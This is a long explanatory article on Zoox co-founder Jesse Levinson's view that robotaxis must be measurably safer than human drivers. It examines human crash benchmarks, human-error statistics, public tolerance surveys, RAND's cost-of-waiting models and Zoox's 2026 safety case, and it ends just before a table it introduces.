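# Jesse Levinson on how safe a robotaxi must be compared with human drivers

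## How human drivers became the yardstick, 2014 to 2019

Jesse Levinson, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, believes that before a robotaxi (a vehicle that carries passengers for hire with no human driver) carries the public, it must be significantly safer than a human driver, and its developer must be able to show this by calculation.

Levinson came to self-driving cars as a researcher at Stanford, which he chose largely because people there were starting to work on them. He took his doctorate under Sebastian Thrun, the first director of Google's self-driving car program. In 2007 he was one of about four people who wrote the software for Stanford's entry in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest held by the Pentagon's research agency in which driverless cars had to drive among other moving vehicles. The night before the race, the organizers released a map file with about twenty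 times more waypoints than the team had prepared for, and the software could not handle it. In Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017), an on-stage interview at the university, Levinson recalled that the team wrote a new algorithm in about three hours and then watched the car drive for six hours without a mistake. He said this was the first time the technology had felt really possible to him.

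Zoox dates from 2014, when Levinson met Tim Kentley-Klay, who had run animation studios in Melbourne and became chief executive. They set out to build a new vehicle instead of fitting sensors to an existing car. It has no steering wheel or pedals and drives equally well in either direction. Amazon now owns the company. In July 2026, as Popa reported in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026), Zoox obtained the first US exemption to charge for rides in such a vehicle, capped at 2,500 vehicles a year. CFi.CN's *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from December, put the fleet at fewer than 100 vehicles in six markets, still far below that cap.

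### What a comparison with human drivers requires

Calling a machine safer than a person requires a human benchmark, which is the rate of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile for human drivers on comparable roads. The official US figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths and about 2.42 million injured people over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or 1.19 deaths and 74 injuries per 100 million miles. The death rate has since fallen to an estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

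The same data are easier to use as miles per event, the average distance driven between events of one kind. A higher figure means safer driving. The table below divides the 2024 mileage by several counts. The counts that include unreported crashes come from the National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit.

| Event (United States, 2024) | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of a crash | 39,254 | 84 million |
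| Injured person | 2.42 million | 1.36 million |
| Police-reported crash | 6.18 million | 533,000 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 10.9 million | 301,000 |
| Crash, including unreported ones | 13.1 million | 251,000 |
| Vehicle in a crash, including unreported ones | 23.3 million | 141,000 |

A company could truthfully say that human drivers crash once every 533,000 miles or once every 141,000. The rows that count vehicles are fairer for a fleet, because an operator records every crash that any of its vehicles is in. A collision between two human drivers should therefore count twice. An operator that also logs every scrape should compare itself with a human figure that includes scrapes nobody reported to the police. Comparisons were rarely this careful when Levinson was first making his case. The World Economic Forum's *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* (2018)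 called most comparisons to date "at best uneven, and at worst, unfair".

Even the count of deaths depends on definitions. NSC includes people who die within a year of the crash, while NHTSA includes only those who die within 30 days. By its definition, NSC counted 42,789 deaths in 2024. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for that period, about a tenth above the government's estimate.

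The human benchmark also has to cover the same kinds of roads as the robotaxi. A driverless vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours it is intended for, and Zoox's is in cities. According to NHTSA, pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles made up 31% of urban road deaths in 2024 but 9% of rural ones, so a national average reflects a different mix of dangers from the one a city robotaxi faces. The average also includes motorcycling, which no robotaxi replaces. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists and 0.78 for occupants of passenger cars, not counting anyone the car hits.

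The comparison also depends on which human driver is used. The average includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of the 2024 deaths. Excluding those deaths while keeping the mileage the same lowers the rate from 1.19 to about 0.83. By this estimate, which is rough because it still counts the drunk drivers' miles, a robotaxi ten times safer than the average driver would be only about seven times safer than a sober one. A careful professional driver would be a stricter standard still, but none of these national figures isolates such drivers.

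The human benchmark also changes over time. TRIP reports that the death rate fell from 1.15 in 2015 to 1.11 in 2019, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025. Because the human rate was about a quarter higher in 2021 than in 2025, a vehicle with a constant record would have compared better with human drivers in 2021.

The last difficulty is that deaths are rare relative to the miles driven. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* notes that humans, for all the deaths, are remarkably safe drivers per mile. Suppose Zoox ran 100 vehicles for 100,000 miles a year each, the annual distance Levinson mentioned in 2017. At the 2026 rate, human drivers covering the same mileage would take nearly ten years to cause one death. A decade without a death would therefore prove very little about such a fleet, and other evidence is needed. Zoox was already investing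 heavily in simulation in 2017, and a developer can present simulation results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The Stanford talk of May 2017

Levinson gave his early view of human drivers as a safety benchmark in that Stanford interview, which Kentley-Klay said was the founders' first event of its kind. Zoox then had about 240 staff, was testing a few modified Toyota Highlanders in Menlo Park, and planned to launch in 2020. An audience member asked how a robot, which has no emotions, would prevent an accident that a human driver might react to more flexibly.

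Levinson began by saying that human error causes 96% of accidents, which he called good news. Kentley-Klay interjected that he did not see how that was good. Levinson answered that it was good for autonomous technology, then said that 40,000 Americans die every year and more than a million are injured, with over a million deaths worldwide. "When that's your starting point," he said, there are many ways to improve. His round numbers were roughly right. NHTSA's rural and urban counts for 2016 add up to about 37,700 deaths, a little under his figure, while his figure for injuries was if anything low.

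Levinson expected the safety improvement to come from better sensing, faster reactions and constant attention. Cameras identify objects, while radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, locate them in three dimensions. A computer that combines the two, looking in all directions at once, can react much faster than a person when somebody speeds, makes a strange turn or steps into the road. It also does not text or drink. Levinson thought Zoox could "get rid of probably around 95% of accidents" simply by being attentive and "not doing stupid things". Preventing the remaining 5% would require really advanced AI that understood people's gestures and emotions, which he thought was further off. He expected about a tenfold improvement before that stage.

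The transcripts of his answer differ on how firmly he put the tenfold figure. The full version has "at least, an order of magnitude", which would make tenfold a minimum. The clip of the same answer, Stanford eCorner's *Safety and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), has "a decent order of magnitude", which is looser. He doesn't mention a measurement behind the figure in either version.

The 95% and tenfold figures measure slightly different things. As an illustration (not Levinson's own calculation), suppose humans would have 100 crashes over a stretch of driving. A machine that prevents 95 of them leaves 5, a twentyfold improvement. But machines also have crashes that no human would have had. If this machine adds 5 of those, the total is 10 and the improvement is tenfold. If it adds 15, the total is 20 and the improvement is fivefold.

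The better a self-driving car is at avoiding human mistakes, the more its safety record depends on its own mistakes. Mary "Missy" Cummings, a safety engineer at George Mason University quoted by Brookings, has warned that self-driving cars might only replace human driving errors with "human coding errors". In one 2021 case in California, a software fault shut down a car's driving system, and the car's momentum carried it into the median of a city street. Levinson considered failures of this general sort but did not quantify them. He told the Stanford audience that ordinary cars are not necessarily safe when several components fail, and that Zoox was designing its vehicle to keep operating through some faults.

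Other companies argued from the same starting point. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) describe how Tesla and General Motors both cited 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide, Tesla in a statement after one of its customers had died in a crash. They criticize this safety rhetoric for fixing public attention on deaths and crowding out broader discussion of what the vehicles were for. Their criticism of the debate is fair, but it leaves open whether the arithmetic was sound. The arithmetic relied heavily on the claim about human error.

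### What the human-error figure measures

Levinson named no source for his 96%, but it is very close to the much-cited 94% in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which the agency weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact and often the last failure in a longer chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes (give or take 2.2 points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown.

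In the same document, NHTSA told readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. Many did so anyway, as Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complained. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey that shows the difference. A 1993 Toyota Camry came down a wet curve near the 40 mph limit, hit standing water, spun and struck a utility pole. The rear tires had no tread left, so the investigators recorded the tires as the critical reason. They also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions and that water had collected on the road, but the coding rule required them to pick one reason. In the 94% of cases where they picked the driver, worn tires or bad roads may also have played a part.

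An older study with a similar headline number has the same weakness. According to Visual Expert, Shinar, one of the study's authors, said that people cite it for the wrong reason. The study identified behavior that, if changed, would have prevented the accident, but a driver can fail to prevent a crash without making what most people would call an error. And, as Hackaday's *Self Driven Uber and Tesla* remarked, it is unsurprising that humans account for a high share of accidents while all the drivers are human. If only self-driving cars were on the road, they would be responsible for 100% of accidents, however few there were.

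The more serious problem for Levinson's purposes is the inference that, because a driver made the last error, an attentive machine would not have crashed. NHTSA's breakdown does not support it. Recognition errors, such as distraction and failing to look properly, made up 41% of the critical reasons assigned to drivers, and sleep and similar lapses another 7%. Together they were the critical reason in about 45% of all the crashes. Decision errors, such as driving too fast and making false assumptions about what others would do, made up 33% of the drivers' share, and poor control of the vehicle 11%.

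The survey's crashes involved about 3.95 million drivers, and investigators assigned the critical reason to 2.05 million of them, or roughly half. A robotaxi that replaces one driver in ordinary traffic removes that driver's errors, but in the other half of cases it has to avoid a crash that starts with someone else's error. Kentley-Klay joked at Stanford that Zoox would need to ban all other cars from America, because the problem was "people hitting us". Levinson's answer was faster reaction, which will help in some of these crashes but not when a truck runs into a robotaxi stopped at a red light.

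### How many crashes attentiveness would prevent

Three years after the talk, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, re-examined case files from the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They considered all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of only the last one, and sorted them into sensing, predicting, planning, execution and incapacitation. They then imagined a future in which all vehicles were self-driving, with perfect sensing and no incapacitation from drink or sleep. Crashes that involved only sensing errors made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver made up 10%. The other 67% could remain. In the illustration above, 100 crashes would become 67, making driving about one and a half times as safe.

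The result depends on a condition that some headlines left out. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) presents it as what might happen if automated systems drive too much like people. Jessica Cicchino, one of the researchers, told Claims Journal, in *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020), that the aim was to show what would happen if designers failed to address the other kinds of error. IIHS cites the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its system at first struggled to identify her. Better perception would have addressed only part of the problem, because even after identifying her, the system failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car and then failed to make the right evasive maneuver.

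Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected in Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) that the study wrongly assumed automated cars could prevent only crashes due to perception errors or incapacitation. The group put the avoidable share at 72%. That is close to the most the study's own data allow if automated cars are also assumed to obey the law. Speeding figured in 23% of crashes and illegal maneuvers in 15%, and adding both to the original 33% gives 71%, assuming no overlap. Levinson's phrase about "not doing stupid things" plausibly covers both behaviors. Even so, preventing 72 crashes in 100 would leave 28, a reduction by a factor of about three and a half.

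The IIHS estimate is probably too unfavorable to Levinson, for two reasons. Its count of preventable crashes excludes those in which a driver misjudged a gap or another car's speed, although lidar and radar measure both directly. The survey also covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it missed the hours when drunk driving is likely to cause a larger share of crashes. Incapacitation of all kinds accounts for 10% of the crashes in the survey, whereas alcohol-impaired driving alone figures in 30% of US road deaths. A robotaxi whose only advantage was never being drunk or asleep may well prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

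The direction and some of the mechanism of the 2017 claim hold up, but the figure of 95% from attentiveness and good sense does not. Attention and sobriety would remove between a third and a half of the crashes in the survey. Strict obedience to traffic law might take that toward 70%, provided that the machine adds few crashes of its own and that most other vehicles are automated too. The IIHS work does not rule out a tenfold gain, but that would require a net reduction of 90 crashes in 100, which means preventing about 57 of the 67 that the researchers expected to remain. To do that, a vehicle has to anticipate other road users and choose its speed and evasive maneuvers better than people do. Levinson had treated much of that understanding as a problem for the last 5%.

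## Why Levinson asks for more than human-level safety, 2020 to 2024

In 2017 Levinson had expected a tenfold improvement over human drivers. By 2021 he was saying that self-driving vehicles had to be safer than human drivers before they were released. Amazon had bought Zoox in 2020, and Zoox had unveiled its new vehicle that December. In an interview for a podcast about Amazon, Levinson told GeekWire that Zoox was working through rare and difficult situations to make the vehicle "not just as safe as humans, but meaningfully safer than humans". He said a developer had to be able to call its vehicle "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans before you unleash it".

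Levinson wanted robotaxis to be safer than human drivers by some margin, and he wanted that margin proven before the public rode in them. These are separate requirements, because a car could be five times safer than people without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and a developer with enough data could demonstrate an improvement of only 10%. He said it was not appropriate to run some experiments, find that the vehicle seemed pretty good and then see what happened in the real world. The proof had to come from systems engineering, simulation and road testing. The need for proof was also one of his reasons for building a whole vehicle, since he thought the developer of a safety-critical system needed to own all of it to validate it.

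Levinson put no number on "meaningfully" or "significantly". He explained his caution by saying that a robotaxi is a safety-critical device and that rushing one to market would "quickly backfire".

A large safety margin is much easier to prove than a small one. To show from deaths alone, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles are safer than the 2024 average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 250 million miles without a death. Vehicles ten times safer than average have a 74% chance of covering that distance without one, compared with 7% for vehicles 10% safer than average and 5% for vehicles no safer than average.

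Even if the vehicle were ten times as safe as human drivers, a fleet driving 10 million miles a year would need 25 years to cover enough miles to demonstrate its safety. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because test fleets cannot drive that far and only wide adoption would supply the miles.

### The Disrupt interview and the comparison with Tesla

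Levinson gave a fuller reason for the margin on 30 October 2024, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco. He said it was Zoox's "fundamental belief" that robotaxis should be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Business Insider's *Tesla's self-driving mode is 'a bit stressful' to use* (2024) paraphrased his reason, which was that people are less tolerant of mistakes made by robots. This fits his earlier warning, since a rushed launch could backfire if the public won't tolerate the robotaxis' mistakes. "Significantly safer" was still Zoox's benchmark in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

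He also said on stage that Zoox had "achieved that internal safety readiness" needed to launch, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Zoox Custom Robotaxis Are Finally Coming To San Francisco, Las Vegas* (2024). Zoox planned to put its vehicles on the streets in San Francisco and Las Vegas within weeks, starting with employee rides in San Francisco.

Tesla had announced a robotaxi that month, and the interviewer asked whether regulation or technology was the bigger obstacle to it. Teslarati's *Tesla’s FSD bashed by Zoox executive ahead of robotaxi rollout* quotes Levinson as answering that "they don't have technology that works". He meant technology so reliable that the car needs no person in it. A driver-assistance system drives most of the time but then needs somebody to take over. Levinson owned a Tesla and sometimes used its Full Self-Driving software, which requires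 constant supervision. He found it stressful because it usually did the right thing, lulled him into complacency and then did the wrong thing.

The distinction also affects what a safety record can show, because a supervised car's crashes reflect both the software and the supervisor. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, reports that safety drivers in California's test fleets made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. The fleets' crash counts therefore reveal little about how the cars would have done without safety drivers.

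For Tesla, Electrek's *Elon Musk snaps at Zoox co-founder over critical Tesla FSD comments* (2024) gives about 30 miles between takeovers and 150 between critical ones. Human drivers go about 141,000 miles between crashes, including unreported ones. Many of Tesla's critical takeovers are probably unnecessary, but to match human drivers, all but about one in 940 would have to be. Levinson had good reason to say that the software of 2024 still needed a supervisor.

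His claim about the cause was weaker. Tesla relies on cameras, while Zoox and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, add radar and lidar. Levinson said that no technology could drive as safely as a human using camera images alone, and that such technology was "not close to existing". He said a robotaxi "especially safer than a human" would need significantly more hardware than Tesla was fitting. The high bar matters to this argument because people drive mainly by eye, so cameras might in principle be enough for human-level driving, but sensors that measure distance directly are an obvious way to exceed it. The bar also suits Zoox commercially, since it competes with Tesla and has already committed to the extra sensors.

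Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that Zoox "would be dead already" if Amazon had not bailed it out, which did not address the technical point. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, had offered a better defense a month earlier. He said that Tesla uses lidar only while gathering training data, and that leaving it out of customers' cars makes the system much easier to scale. Tesla also argues that footage from its many customers prepares the software for unusual situations. These are good arguments about cost and learning, but they don't show that a camera-only car will end up safer than a person.

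Landymore (2024), in *Elon Musk Rages at Self-Driving CEO*, reported that Levinson also dismissed the idea that Tesla could launch a driverless service in 2025. He was right about the launch, since Tesla's service opened in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervision. His claim about cameras looks weaker now. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to over a million by 3 September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include supervised driving. The fleet now exceeds 1,300 vehicles.

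Camera-based cars can therefore carry passengers without a supervisor on board, which is more than Levinson's answer led his audience to expect. In a million miles, average human drivers would be in about three police-reported crashes and would most likely cause no deaths, so a mileage total without a crash count can't show whether the cars are as safe as people. Waymo, which uses a fuller set of sensors, had passed 200 million miles by August.

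### How much safer people want robots to be

If people tolerate robots' mistakes less than humans' mistakes, they should reject a machine whose safety record they would accept from a human driver. Peng Liu, an industrial engineer then at Tianjin University, and his colleagues tested this by surveying 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Each respondent considered either human driving or self-driving and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and found that, for the same share of people to accept the risk, deaths had to be four to five times rarer with self-driving cars than with human drivers.

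Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, then repeated the survey in South Korea. The average factor for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

As a more direct check, they asked Korean students to rate their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. The score was 6.1 for a taxi with a human driver of average safety and 4.6 for an equally safe self-driving taxi. A new group, told that the self-driving taxi was five times safer, gave it 5.6, which was no longer significantly below the human driver's score, although these students still reported more fear. In the equal-safety experiments, lower trust explained why people accepted the risk less, while fear did not.

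These results support Levinson, but the numbers are rough. The samples were not representative, and the respondents had no experience of a real self-driving car. Goodall found that the US crash and death rates given in the first survey were about a quarter of the real ones. People also tolerate more risk than they say they accept. The risk that half the Chinese respondents would accept from human drivers was about one ninetieth of China's actual road death rate, yet people there still travel by car. The ratio between the risks people accept from machines and from human drivers is therefore more believable than any absolute threshold, such as the hundredfold improvement that Liu's team called "broadly acceptable" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

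Azim Shariff's surveys in the United States also found that people wanted self-driving cars to be very safe, but only partly because the driver was a machine. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 people how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves highly wanted a safer car. But respondents were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

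A later experiment with about 1,900 people separated the two effects. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human ride-hailing driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. Those people then rated themselves lower and asked less of human drivers, but they did not significantly lower their demands on the self-driving car. The relevant figure for Levinson's argument is the gap of 11 percentage points between the two requirements. It can't be compared directly with Liu's factor of four to five, because a driver's rank does not translate into a crash rate. Goodall points out that many drivers never crash, so a car required to match the top 1% might never be allowed a crash.

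Levinson's reason therefore justifies asking for more than human-level safety, and Liu's surveys suggest robotaxis would need to be about five times as safe as human drivers. But a standard based on public tolerance could fall as people get used to the vehicles. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon became comfortable once inside.

They also warn that safety promises can do harm. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect them. A company that advertises its robotaxis as much safer than human drivers may face a similar reaction when one crashes, even though meeting Levinson's standard should make crashes rarer.

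### A sober driver as the minimum

Another argument for a safety margin, made by Goodall but not by Levinson in the 2021 interview, does not depend on public opinion. The human average includes impaired drivers, so a machine that only matches it is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober", and nobody would knowingly hire a taxi driver in that state.

Goodall estimated how much less often a "model" driver, one who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crashes. He used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 Americans driving their own cars over three years. Model driving made up about 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes, or 13.5 crashes per million miles compared with 20.2 for all driving. Most of the reduction came from attentiveness. Sobriety alone barely changed the crash rate, presumably because drunk driving is rare, although it accounts for a large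 share of deaths.

By this measure, a robotaxi would have to be about one and a half times as safe as the average driver to match a careful one. That justifies some margin, but much less than fivefold. Drivers with a child in the back seat did better still, with only a third of the average crash rate, though they may also drive at safer times and on safer roads.

### The lives lost by waiting

While developers work toward any bar above human level, people go on driving and dying in crashes. In a 2017 report called *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organization, estimated how waiting would affect the number of deaths. They compared introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The tenfold improvement that Levinson expected in 2017 matches the 90% threshold, since a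 car with a tenth of the crashes is 90% safer. A fivefold improvement would make a car 80% safer, which falls between the 75% and 90% thresholds.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) gives an example that compares introducing self-driving cars early and late. In the early case, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and become 90% safer by 2035. They cover 80% of US miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late case, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. In all 500 scenarios, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run.

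Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that their model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. The user supplies both, along with assumptions about total driving, the safety of ordinary cars and whether older automated cars can be upgraded, and the results depend on these inputs. The most important assumption for Levinson's case is that automated cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If simulation and a small test fleet can produce much of that improvement, as Zoox is in effect betting, waiting does less harm.

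RAND was also modeling a rule for a whole country, whereas Levinson was deciding when one company should start. A fleet that drove 10 million miles a year and was 10% safer than the average human driver would prevent about one death every 84 years. Delaying a fleet that small would have almost no direct effect on deaths. The effect becomes large only if the delay also holds back the millions of cars that might follow, or if regulators impose the same bar on every company.

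The main reply to RAND is that an early crash could turn the public against the technology. Kalra accepted this, saying that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt" and that the right answer probably lay somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said he had no influence on the report.) Liu and colleagues argue that most people might not approve of a 10% rule at all, but concede that a fivefold requirement could keep the cars from getting the road experience they need to reach that level.

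RAND's example gives a rough idea of how likely the backlash would have to be to justify waiting. If it only kept the cars off the road until 2040, starting early would still save at least as many lives as waiting. If it ended their use for good soon after launch, waiting until 2040 would save more lives on average only if the chance of such a backlash was above 47%, assuming that waiting removed the danger entirely. The threshold is much lower for a shorter delay. If waiting meant saving 100,000 fewer of the 1.1 million lives, a 9% chance would be enough to justify it. Levinson's caution is therefore easiest to defend if Zoox can reach its margin within a few years.

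## How Zoox calculates whether its robotaxi meets the bar, 2025 and 2026

At the HumanX conference in Las Vegas in March 2025, Levinson said that a vehicle with no driver has to be "just profoundly good". It has to work 99.9% of the time, with "a lot of nines", according to PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO*. He did not say what the percentage counts. If it counts miles driven without a crash, 99.9% would mean a crash every 1,000 miles, which is far worse than human drivers. They average 141,000 miles between crashes, or 99.9993%, which is five nines. For miles without a death, human drivers reach almost eight nines. Becoming ten times safer adds one nine to each figure.

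Levinson also described an argument inside Zoox about how to demonstrate such reliability. Many good engineers wanted to keep a steering wheel and pedals in the robotaxi until the company could show that people rarely needed to take over. He compared this to a comfort blanket, and Zoox left the controls out. The robotaxi therefore couldn't build up a record with someone supervising from a driver's seat, as Waymo's test drivers had done for millions of miles. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, later told Axios that the company had to rely on analysis, simulation and data "rather than just driving a lot of miles". Zoox does test its software with safety drivers, but in ordinary cars rather than the robotaxi.

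In June 2025 Levinson told the Society for Science, a US nonprofit, that the safety case was Zoox's biggest technical challenge. In CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*, he defined it as a set of quantitative arguments that the vehicle will drive more safely than a human in the same environment. He said the safety case took so much work because, besides making the vehicle safe enough, "you have to prove that it's that safe". In another extract on CEOInterviews, he said Zoox had to handle "whatever the world might throw at us with superhuman safety" and to quantify that. Vargas, in *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, reported that Zoox also wanted this work to build public trust.

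Much of the proof comes from simulation, for reasons the founders gave at Stanford in 2017. (The Stanford eCorner transcript does not name the speaker, but the answer reads as Levinson's.) After ten million labeled pictures of cars, software can recognize a car, so further road miles are mainly useful for the rare events they reveal. Those events accumulate slowly on the road. Waymo had by then driven a few million miles and publicly mentioned a few dozen really strange cases. A simulator can produce artificial camera, radar and lidar data and run the entire driving software on it. It can also combine problems, such as an odd object and a broken sensor, which matters because serious failures usually involve two or three things at once. The founders added that nobody could manually drive a million miles after every software update.

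### The Safety Case Framework

Zoox published its Safety Case Framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. In an article on the framework, which the news site CleanTechnica reposted, Zoox gives its target as "significantly safer than a human driver". The method and assumptions are Zoox's own, and publishing them is not independent certification, as Axios pointed out.

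Zoox first builds a human benchmark from published US data. It takes crashes and deaths from two NHTSA databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. It also uses SHRP 2, a study of Americans driving their own cars, which Goodall used too. Zoox splits the data by road speed and weights the results to match the roads in the robotaxi's operational design domain. In an invented example, people crash once every 100,000 miles on 25 mph streets and once every 200,000 miles on 45 mph roads. The benchmark for a robotaxi that drives 80% of its miles on the 25 mph streets and the rest on the 45 mph roads would then be one crash every 111,000 miles or so. Zoox also checks the benchmark against the mileage and events of its own test fleet. It does not mention removing drunk or distracted drivers from the data, so the benchmark is presumably the average driver.

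Zoox's main measure of its own vehicles is CIF, which consists of separate estimated rates for collisions, injuries and fatalities, each in miles per event, so a robotaxi could do well on collisions and badly on deaths, or the reverse. CIF counts injuries from the lowest level of the standard medical scale upward, and it counts harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

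Most of the work goes into estimating the risk from the driving software. Zoox's simulation tools search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then generate variations on them. Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets such conditions. As a simplified example, if the fleet meets a situation once every 10,000 miles and the software crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated runs, that situation adds one collision every 10 million miles. Zoox also replays recorded drives through the newest software, favoring rare and dangerous moments. It stages scenes that test the sensors on closed courses, because these are hard to simulate accurately. Finally, it runs the new software in test cars on public roads, with people monitoring.

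The weighting is less reliable for rare events. A simulator can run a situation thousands of times, but only road data can show how often it occurs. If a fleet has encountered a situation three times, its true frequency could be anywhere from about a fifth of the observed frequency to nearly three times that frequency. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate. An easy one to overlook is heavy smoke over a fire scene, which a Zoox robotaxi drove into in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*.

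Zoox adds the risk from the vehicle and operations to the software risk. For the vehicle, engineers follow ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. They list what could fail, rate how dangerous each failure would be, and inject faults to see whether the backups work. For operations, Zoox estimates how often its remote staff might make a mistake or their tools might malfunction. These staff suggest routes but never drive. Hommes told Axios she believed no other company added up all the risk in this way.

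The risks have to be added as rates, because miles per event cannot be summed. If software caused one collision every 500,000 miles, and the vehicle and operations each caused one every 5 million, the total would be 2.4 collisions per million miles, or one every 417,000 miles. However safe the vehicle was, the total could not fall below the software's own rate of 2 per million.

Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, Zoox recalculates the total and checks it against its targets. If the estimate does not meet them, Zoox does not put the change on public roads. Zoox can also restrict or ground the fleet when something on the road reveals an unexpected risk.

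Zoox concedes that CIF is not sufficient for rare situations in which a good driver would avoid a collision. These situations often involve pedestrians or cyclists, but they are so rare that failing them barely changes the average. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of simulated tests, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as "nominal human drivers". This is a lower bar than the "superhuman safety" Levinson had spoken of for any situation the vehicle might encounter. Zoox does not explain what "nominal" means, so it is unclear how much lower the bar is. If a nominal driver is a sober, attentive one, a robotaxi that matched this driver would already do better than the human average.

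### What 3 million miles can test

Hommes said Zoox compares the fleet's actual performance with its predictions, and that 3 million miles gave "quite a high confidence" in those predictions. The fleet had passed 1 million miles only in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Three million miles is far too few to compare death rates. At 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over that distance. Even a vehicle with ten times that death rate would have a 70% chance of causing none.

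The 250 million miles mentioned earlier come from the rule of three. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3, so a developer needs to drive three times the human average of 84 million miles per death without a death. At Zoox's pace since late 2025, that would take around ninety years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument well known in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the RAND report's conclusion that self-driving cars would need "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles".

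Levinson's standard is even harder to prove this way because it includes a margin. Showing that a vehicle is at least five times safer than human drivers takes five times the distance, about 1.26 billion miles without a death.

It takes fewer miles to compare a fleet with human drivers on more frequent events. Waymo publishes human crash rates for the areas where it operates, and *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), calculated other rates from police reports in four urban areas. The table applies these rates to 3 million miles. Its last column gives the most events a fleet could have over that distance and still be shown to be safer than human drivers with 95% confidence.

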